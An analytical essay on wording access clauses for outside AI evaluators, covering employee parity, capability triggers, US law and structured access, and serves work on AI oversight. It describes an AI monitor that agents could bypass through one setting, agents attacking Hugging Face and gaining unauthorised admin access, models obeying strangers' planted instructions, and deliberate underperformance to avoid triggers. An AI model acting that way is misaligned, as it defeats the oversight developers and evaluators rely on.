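### The objection that open wording goes too far

A developer can reasonably object that wording like Article 2's is overbroad and uncertain. Taken literally, all the access that employees have includes payroll records, customers' conversations and plans for unrelated products. A company also can't prepare a secure way to provide access that it can't predict. Charnock and colleagues take such worries seriously, noting that evaluators on the premises may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their review, and that employees may tell them things informally that they would never put in a document.

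The purpose standard answers most of the complaint about breadth. The Commission could not properly ask for payroll records in an evaluation of loss of control, for example, because they are not appropriate to its objectives. On uncertainty, the Commission's recital gives legal certainty and proportionality as the reasons for requiring each decision to specify the access. Uuk also argues that the broad wording itself improves certainty. By naming weights, infrastructure and staff access, the new text reduces the risk of long legal battles between companies and regulators over what the older text meant by "technical means".

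Uuk is right about the types of access people already know. A company that has read Article 2 can prepare for a request for its weights. Uncertainty remains about methods that nobody has invented yet, but a closed list doesn't remove it either. With a closed list, the burden falls on the evaluator, who finds the new method excluded.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a more modest rule for contracts, under which the developer gives the evaluator any additional information it requests unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer must share. The evaluator no longer has to prove in advance that an unexpected lead deserves attention. The developer can still withhold information that needs protecting, but it can't refuse a request merely because the agreement doesn't mention the item.

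### Parity with which employees?

"Employee-level access" is ambiguous unless the rule specifies which employee, since a receptionist and the head of model training may have very different access. Proposals for parity with staff differ mainly in which employees they choose for comparison.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for AI companies to give evaluators "access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees". More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The access would be for the purposes of the evaluation, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. It would match that of senior employees responsible for similar risk assessments and cover systems, data, tools and physical spaces. The signatories also call for candid one-on-one conversations with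 relevant staff. This standard depends more on an employee's job than on rank, which makes it easier to apply.

Apollo Research has called for "employee-equivalent access". Its earlier parity proposal would instead match outside evaluators' access to what the developer used for its own evaluations. The weakness of that proposal is that a developer that does little internal testing could comply while giving outside evaluators little access.

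Charnock and colleagues accept parity with either staff who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. A drafter should probably name both. A company's risk assessors may work mostly from results that other teams send them, in which case parity with them would give an evaluator mostly reports. Alignment researchers are more likely to work directly with the training runs.

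An older proposal bases access on how many staff can use a model, rather than on their job titles. Once at least ten people at a developer can use it, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. If this became law, a government-approved auditor would take METR's place. The proposal included a small login tool that would let the evaluator see changes in staff permissions, under codenames if necessary. This is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and its timing is good because access starts when staff begin using the model rather than when the company prepares to release it. However, it gives the evaluator a right only to the model, not to documents or conversations.

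A company can easily avoid a threshold of ten people by giving only nine access to the model. A few years ago this would have been a minor loophole, because a model with nine users could not have done much of a company's work. Nine people can now supervise thousands of agents, so the drafter should count running copies of the model as well as people.

### What METR received at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team had, along with company hardware and a workspace, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This comparison with internal staff is close to the one the AI Evaluator Forum recommends.

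Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions, and it aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Taken seriously, that aim sets a demanding standard for access, because any system that Anthropic's staff can study and METR's staff can't would leave part of the gap open.

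Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement has also raised doubts about independence. An evaluator that works at the company, on the company's equipment, depends on the company in ways a remote tester doesn't. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having "access comparable to an employee's". They can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. The company acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information such evaluators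 should have, so Anthropic and each evaluator will decide between them what "comparable" means.

### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The company announced the first stage on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations involved are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

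| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems; researchers | Six people for four months, with a list of approved employees |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
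| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on further requests |

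(Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.)

None of this is parity with staff, and the assessors haven't claimed it is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

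The terms are closer to lists with some freedom inside them. METR works under a purpose standard, but only within the chosen run, where it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it goes. It can pursue anything odd it finds there without asking permission, but it can't follow the same behaviour back into an earlier run. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models it receives, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce has no right to that extra access, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI a reason to agree.

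Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it and the partners are credible, but he concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from what Altman had promised.

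In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

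OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both sides have a point, because access can be deep without being broad. Many OpenAI employees probably can't access checkpoints from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, so METR's access is deeper than "employee-like" suggests, but it is also far narrower. An evaluator may most need depth for a capability that somebody has already named, but breadth matters more for one that nobody has thought of, because the first hint could be a complaint in a chat channel or a remark over lunch. Von Arx's criticism is therefore most serious for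 unforeseen capabilities. A lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should have to be present when an assessor hears an employee's concern.

### Hard cases for parity

Even a company that honours a parity clause in good faith will run into cases where the clause gives the wrong answer.

Companies deliberately divide up staff access. Security specialists recommend least privilege, which gives people only the access their tasks require. Charnock and colleagues would apply it to evaluators by limiting their access to that of the relevant staff. But under least privilege, there may be no employee who can see a whole problem. One team may have the training data, another the monitoring records and a third the logs of internal use, while an evaluator investigating a surprise needs all three. A drafter can deal with this by giving the evaluator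 the combined access of several named teams. The evaluator could then see more than almost anyone on the staff, so the developer will reasonably want closer supervision in return.

In the extreme case, nobody has access, as with the model that OpenAI locked away after the Hugging Face incident. A staff parity clause would have given the investigators no more access than they got. Parity only helps here if the clause also covers access that the developer could restore or that staff had on the date of the incident.

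Another difficulty arises when no employee runs the test that the evaluator needs. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting could remove that label from an agent's traffic, which would then bypass the monitoring entirely. METR thought the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

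Staff-level access was necessary for that finding but not sufficient. An ordinary employee who quietly routed agents around the monitor would probably be disciplined. An evaluator needs explicit permission to attack systems, computing power for experiments that no team has budgeted for, and the right to bring its own tools. The words "not limited to" in Article 2 leave room for all three, but a contract that promises "the same access as staff" does not.

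The newest problem is that some of the workers are AI agents. A company may let an agent read code across many projects, start experiments and use credentials that no individual employee holds. If the parity clause covers only employees, the evaluator may not see what the agents can reach. Agents also sometimes acquire access that nobody gave them, as in OpenAI's incident, where a model gained administrator access to an internal system.

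Evaluators need to inspect an agent's permissions but don't usually need to use them, and a developer would be right to hesitate before handing them over. Charnock and colleagues list suitable records, including the tools and websites that agents may use, the data and infrastructure they can actually reach, and who approved each increase in permissions. They also propose testing whether agents could obtain computing power that nobody had granted. They knew of no trial of this kind of assessment, so a drafter can't copy terms that have already worked.

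### One surprise under each wording

Suppose an evaluator has six weeks to examine a model that a developer uses internally. In the second week she notices that copies of the model follow instructions that unknown agents left in shared files, even when they conflict with the developer's. She wants to run 200 copies together to see how far the behaviour spreads. She also wants to examine the training tasks that might have rewarded it, search internal usage logs for real cases, and talk to the engineer who designed the tasks.

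Under a closed list, her agreement gives her the inputs and outputs of one named model, its log-probabilities, its system prompt and 500 transcripts. She can probably run a few copies side by side and show that the behaviour is real. The list excludes the training tasks, the internal logs and the engineer, so she asks for an amendment. The developer may agree, as OpenAI did several times during the Hugging Face investigation, but it may refuse or take four weeks to answer. In either case, she can report that the model obeys strangers, but not why, or whether it is already doing so inside the company.

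Under a purpose standard, the result depends on how the parties stated the purpose. If the purpose was to find out whether the model helps with cyberattacks, the developer can fairly say that obeying strangers is a different subject. If it was to find out whether the model might act against its developer's instructions, all four requests fit. The developer could still argue that 20 copies are enough and that a written summary of the training tasks would be appropriate. The Commission would settle that argument in the first instance under Article 2, but under most contracts the developer would settle it and could decide in its own favour.

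Parity with the risk-assessment team could be much faster. If that team can search the internal logs, she can search them the same afternoon without explaining why. But the training tasks may belong to another team, and then she can't get them unless the clause also names alignment researchers. She can run 200 copies only if someone on the staff has the computing budget for it. She can speak to the engineer if the clause covers conversations, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, an engineer who wasn't on the approved list could not have a substantive conversation with her until OpenAI had joined in.

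Each wording would get her something that the others might not, which is a good reason to combine them. A contract could adapt Article 2 along these lines:

> To assess whether any model that the Developer trains or uses could cause serious harm, the Evaluator may use the access listed in Schedule 1 and all access to such models that the Developer's risk-assessment staff and alignment researchers have. The Evaluator may also inspect the permissions of any automated system that works on such models. The Developer shall grant any further access that the Evaluator requests for this purpose, unless it gives a specific written reason for refusing.

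Schedule 1 would hold recurring points, such as the minimum number of days, versions without safety filters, and a computing budget. The purpose refers to harm rather than any particular capability, and covers models the developer uses as well as those it releases, so the evaluator's unexpected finding falls within it as soon as she makes it. The clause would still need an exception for customers' data. It would also need someone to judge the developer's reasons, because a bad reason can still be specific and in writing.

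## Writing clauses triggered by measured capabilities

An evaluator who has to ask for more access may wait weeks for an answer and may be refused. With a capability trigger, the evaluator gets the access without asking, even if the developer has since changed its mind. But the drafter has to choose the measurement and the level that triggers access before anyone has built the model.

### The six parts of a trigger

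The clause "If the model gets much better at hacking, the evaluator gets more access" is too vague to serve as a trigger, because the two sides could disagree about whether the model had gotten much better. A usable version specifies six things.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | The length of cyberattack task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long an expert would take | The parties argue about which test counts |
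| Level | 10 hours | Every result is "approaching" the threshold |
| Who measures | The evaluator, on a model and computing power that the developer supplies | The developer marks its own work |
| How often | Monthly, and before staff start using a new model | The model passes the level between tests |
| What access follows | White-box access within 14 days | The parties hold a meeting |
| What happens if nobody measures | Access changes as if the model had reached the level | The developer avoids the trigger by not testing |

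The last part is easy to forget, and leaving it out gives the developer a reason not to test. If a missed test has the same effect as a high score, the developer has a reason to make sure the test happens. (The clause should make an exception for delays that the evaluator causes.)

### If-then commitments, and whose behaviour they change

Developers already publish capability thresholds that a drafter might hope to borrow. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an account of the third version, describes the original approach as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in weapons-relevant biology, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place.

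The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had put stricter safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need even stronger ones. These safeguards were internal, and outsiders did not gain access in either case.

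Anthropic loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards in February 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out what the company still promises regardless of what its competitors do. At the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, it will maintain at least its existing protections against misuse and theft. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage by a model, it will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue the goals in a published safety roadmap.

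The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar pattern across its member companies. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to apply mitigations and evaluate the remaining risk. Outside assessment is optional, and developers choose its timing and depth. But the Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached a threshold, which is a good reason for a contract to require them at that point.

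Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a partial exception. Its plan for the automated-research threshold includes risk reports that at least one "disinterested external party" will review. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to an outside check of the company's argument, though the reviewer may not be able to test the model. Without a trigger, a right to outside review can easily go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, was authorised to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

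A drafter who borrows a published threshold should copy its text into the access agreement. If the agreement refers instead to "the threshold in the developer's current policy", the developer can change the trigger without asking the evaluator. Anthropic's public list of versions of its policy shows that five took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also list an updated threshold for automated AI research.

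### Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold

Even when a capability threshold is carefully defined, it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached it, as the automated-research threshold shows. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress in overall capabilities.

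Doubling here means as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate would give that gain in one year. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

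The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

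METR read the private version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts, and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by July. (Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but it quotes the company's filings directly.)

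Soon afterwards, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's separate assessment of research at the company in October. She works at METR but had no part in that assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 published the day before, it had stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one in the prospectus is about where the research is heading and the earlier one is about a single model.

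No available measurement can distinguish a 1.97-fold increase in the rate of AI progress from a twofold one. METR's October assessment estimated that scores on Anthropic's general capability index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That result would not set off a trigger that fires when the central estimate reaches two, but it would set off one that fires unless the developer can show with 95% confidence that the figure is below two.

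For access, the second wording is better. It will sometimes trigger access too early, and the developer will then have shown an evaluator more than it had to. That takes up staff time and weakens confidentiality, but it does much less harm than stopping a training run by mistake, so a drafter can accept more false alarms in a clause about access than in one about a pause.

The words "or expect" are also worth copying, with some care. Measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. An agreement could use both an observed level, which the evaluator measures, and an expected level, which the developer must declare to the evaluator along with the forecasts behind it.

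The previous round supports letting the evaluator take the measurements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, which relied on a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. In a survey that small, an error of one response could decide whether a clause is triggered.

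None of these findings changed METR's access. METR was at Anthropic under a separate arrangement and would have seen the same material even if the acceleration had been 1.2.

### How far below the level of concern to set the trigger

Even a perfectly measured trigger fires late if tests are rare or access takes a long time to arrange. Say the indicator doubles every *D* months, the evaluator tests every *T* months, and new access takes *S* months to arrange. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger level the day after a test. Nobody knows for *T* months, and the evaluators then wait another *S* months. The indicator doubles (*T* + *S*)/*D* times in that period, so by the time they start it has grown by a factor of

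2^((*T* + *S*)/*D*).

If the indicator doubles every four months (*D* = 4), tests are six months apart (*T* = 6) and arranging access takes two months (*S* = 2), the delay is at most eight months. The indicator doubles twice in that time, so it can be four times the trigger level when evaluators begin. With monthly tests and two weeks to arrange access, the worst-case delay is a month and a half and the factor is about 1.3. If the model passes the trigger level midway between six-monthly tests and access still takes two months, the factor is about 2.4.

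The drafter finds the trigger by dividing the level of concern by this factor. For example, an evaluator may want white-box access before a model can succeed half the time at cyberattack tasks that would take an expert 40 hours. The trigger then has to be 10 hours on the slow schedule, but it can be about 31 hours on the fast one.

The result depends heavily on *D*, which can change during the agreement. A doubling every four months is eightfold growth in a year, close to the ninefold baseline in Anthropic's illustration. METR estimated in October that progress on the general index had sped up by a factor of 1.9. The index rises by points rather than by doubling, so the simplest way to use the figure is to assume that the doubling time has shortened by the same factor, from 4 months to about 2.1. Hacking may have sped up by more or less than the general index. The table shows where the trigger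 has to be if the level of concern is 40 hours.

| Speed of progress, compared with a doubling every 4 months | Tests every 6 months, 2 months to arrange access | Tests every month, 2 weeks to arrange access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 10 hours | 31 hours |
| 1.5 times (low end of METR's interval) | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| 1.9 times (METR's central estimate) | 2.9 hours | 24 hours |
| 2.8 times (high end) | 50 minutes | 19 hours |

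On the slow schedule, the right trigger could be anywhere from 50 minutes to 5 hours across METR's interval. If a drafter chose 10 hours based on the older growth rate and growth were 1.9 times as fast, evaluators would get access to a model that could already handle tasks of about 140 hours. On the fast schedule, the right trigger ranges only from 19 to 27 hours, so a wrong guess about growth does much less harm. Frequent testing can therefore partly replace good forecasting, which is useful because even specialists' forecasts in this field have been some way off.

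If the calculation gives a level that current models have already passed, the trigger serves no purpose, and the parties should either test more often or grant the access from the start.

*T* is usually longer than *S*, so there is more to gain from cutting it. If *D* is four months, testing every six months with instant access gives a factor of 2.8, while testing monthly and taking two months to arrange access gives 1.7. But reducing *S* is cheaper, because the parties can complete security checks, open accounts and agree confidentiality terms before the trigger fires, whereas every extra round of testing costs money.

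The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models arrive one at a time, and the August risk report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale." It helps to test each new model before staff start using it, as well as on fixed dates, and to lower the trigger further to allow for measurement error. If a test may understate a model's ability by half, for example because the evaluator hasn't found the best way to prompt it, the trigger should be half what the formula gives, or 5 hours instead of 10.

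### A trigger measures only what it names

Better timing does not help with an ability that no indicator measures. A trigger based on cyberattack tasks might well have fired before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a score from testing one copy at a time would not have shown how the agents organised themselves. The evaluator would have gained deeper access because of the cyberattack risk and might then have discovered the agents' ability to organise by luck.

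An indicator can also stop working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate them. The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos. If the trigger level lies beyond what the test can measure, the clause will never take effect, however capable the model becomes. A drafter can avoid this by treating a saturated test as a crossed threshold. The developer then has to help find a harder test or accept the extra access.

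Evaluation awareness can have the same effect, since a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms can score below the trigger. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, and a trigger that hasn't fired shouldn't be treated as a finding that the model is safe.

The choice of indicator matters even for an ability that everyone already anticipates. Cotra calculates that a clause triggered when "AI doubles our researchers' productivity" would fire far earlier than Anthropic's threshold, although the two sound similar. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, which also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one input to more capable models. On her simple model, researchers would have to work perhaps four to nine times as fast to double overall progress at the start, and around ten times as fast after some months,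 as easy ideas run out. Because it would fire sooner, a productivity trigger might make a good early indicator. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Triggers that don't name a dangerous ability

Drafters can partly get around the naming problem with indicators that respond to change in general.

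Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the simplest trigger. The developer knows it before training ends, nobody has to design a test, and a model can't distort it by deliberately underperforming. But compute is an input, and as algorithms improve, the same amount produces a more capable model, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so a trigger based on faster compute growth would have missed one of the most important changes of 2026. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers or models an agreement covers, but a poor way to detect unexpected gains in capability.

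A jump in a general index comes closer. An index such as Anthropic's combines results from many benchmarks, so a sudden rise suggests that something has changed even if nobody knows what. But the jump needs a precise definition. METR's figure of 1.9 fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and Brinsa reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had made a single step up and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. An index trigger should therefore specify the index version, the method and the baseline period, and should cover unreleased models.

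Of the possible triggers, results outside a forecast range come closest to measuring surprise. Before training ends, the developer and the evaluator each write down the range in which they expect the next model's results to fall, and a result outside the range changes access. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's estimate of 1.9 would have set off a trigger based on his forecast. The range should also have a lower end, because an unexpectedly poor result may mean that the model is underperforming on purpose. Anthropic already forecasts a future model's metrics and has shown those forecasts to METR, so the extra work would be small.

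A developer that wants to avoid the trigger can forecast a very wide range, so the evaluator should make a forecast too. Some results will also fall outside the range by chance. With 20 independent tests and a 90% range for each, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect two misses and will have at least one about 88% of the time, so a single miss means very little. Requiring five misses reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 4%, though the true figure will be higher because real test results tend to rise and fall together.

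A trigger can also depend on measurements of the company instead of the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor figures like these. If oversight fell while AI's share of the research rose, that would be a good reason to give an evaluator more access, even if every model's test scores looked ordinary.

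A clause triggered by an incident requires no forecast or benchmark. The parties define an event, such as a model reaching a system it had no permission to use, and access changes when it occurs, regardless of which capability made it possible. The weakness is that access changes only after something has gone wrong. Including near misses and incidents at other developers helps, because these can warn a company before it has a similar accident.

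An expert alert relies on a person to notice what the indicators miss. Under the EU's AI Act, a formal alert from the scientific panel can lead to an evaluation. The developer can't predict when an alert will come, and a panel that sees only public information will often be late. An evaluator who already has some access is better placed to raise the alarm.

A drafter doesn't have to choose only one of these. The following clause combines several:

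> The Evaluator shall run the tests in Schedule 2 on each Covered Model monthly and before the Developer's staff first use it. The Developer shall provide white-box access within 14 days if:
>
> (a) the upper end of the 95% interval for any result reaches the level in Schedule 2;
>
> (b) five or more results fall outside either party's forecast range;
>
> (c) a model gains access to a system it had no permission to use; or
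>
> (d) the Evaluator gives written reasons for suspecting a serious capability that Schedule 2 does not cover.
>
> If the Developer prevents a scheduled test, or a model's score is too high for the test to measure, the Developer shall provide access as if the model had reached the level.

A developer might fairly object that (d) lets the evaluator demand white-box access at any time, which makes the rest of the clause pointless. One answer is to limit the use of (d), for example to twice a year, and to have access lapse after 30 days unless the evaluator has found something to support the suspicion. Most access would still come through the measured triggers, but the evaluator could also investigate something strange.

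### What starts a legal duty in the United States

American law mostly uses the broader kinds of trigger, and rarely to give outsiders access.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to give any evaluators access.

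The law's second trigger is a "critical safety incident", which a developer must normally report to the state within 15 days. The breach of Hugging Face didn't qualify. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is narrow and centres on death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach injured nobody, and the agents responsible were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

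It makes sense to treat evaluations differently, because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and developers would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. But the Hugging Face attack went beyond the test environment and reached another company's computers. A better exception would cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. An access agreement can use this narrower exception regardless of the statute, and can count unauthorised access as an incident even if nobody gets hurt.

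New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, also bases its requirements on both developer size and incidents. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline means the state learns of incidents sooner, but the Act doesn't require developers to report events that fall outside its definition of a safety incident.

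By contrast, the executive order of June 2026 uses a measured capability to trigger a request for access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

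| | What starts the duty | What follows | Who gains access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, by size | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Public safety documents | Nobody |
| SB 53, by incident | A "critical safety incident" | A report to the state, normally within 15 days | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | Size, and a safety incident | Public safety documents, and a report within 72 hours | Nobody |
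| June 2026 executive order | A classified level on a cyber benchmark | A request to participating developers | The US government, for up to 30 days |

The Federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standards. Some secrecy is defensible, since a developer that knew the exact level could aim just below it, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark has saturated. And because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, it wouldn't cover a model that was unexpectedly good at designing pathogens but only ordinary at hacking.

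The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it imposes no duties yet. Anthropic had circulated a draft law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes as a variation on the bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz objects to how much state law the draft would have overridden. An override could also affect private contracts. If a contract defines an incident as "any event reportable under SB 53", the evaluator is limited to the statute's narrow definition and could lose even that if Congress overrides the state's law. Writing the definition out in full avoids both problems.

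## Structured access: building a channel that can be deepened

A developer can meet a contractual deadline to provide white-box access within 14 days of a trigger only if it has already built a safe way to do so. The usual way is structured access, in which evaluators use the model under controls while it stays with the developer. The weakness of this approach is that evaluators can use only the functions somebody has already built for the needs they expected.

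### From copies to controlled use

Meta's experience with its LLaMA model shows what structured access is meant to prevent. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where Meta could no longer control who had it.

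In 2022 Toby Shevlane described an alternative in which the developer keeps the software and lets people interact with it at arm's length. The developer can then decide who uses the system and withdraw permission later. Shevlane was writing about AI users in general. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager asked what outside researchers would need, and distinguished several kinds of access, including sampling a model's outputs, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They also found "little clarity regarding the functionality that would be most useful for researchers", as Hurel and colleagues note.

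A researcher with her own copy of a model can try a new method the day she thinks of it, but one who works through a developer's channel may have to wait for someone to write the function, check that it is secure and amend the contract. A new capability may keep growing during that wait, so a drafter should ask how quickly the developer can deepen the channel as well as how deep it is now.

### Four kinds of channel

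Developers don't seem to publish how long they take to add a new kind of access, so the last column below gives rough estimates based on the work involved. The estimates assume that the developer wants to help.

| Channel | What an evaluator can do | What stays hidden | Time to add a new kind of access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research interface | Send many prompts, read log-probabilities, fine-tune through set functions | Weights, documents, and any internal activity that no function returns | Days to switch on an existing function, perhaps months to build one |
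| Secure remote environment | Run her own code next to the model, and read or change its internal activity | Other models, usage logs, and anything else outside the environment | Days if her own code can do it, weeks or more for a new source of data |
| On-site room | Read sensitive transcripts and question staff under supervision | Whatever the company hasn't loaded onto the machines | Hours for a document, days for a large dataset |
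| Company machines | Use internal tools and search internal records | Systems that her account can't open | Hours if she only needs permission, otherwise as long as staff wait |

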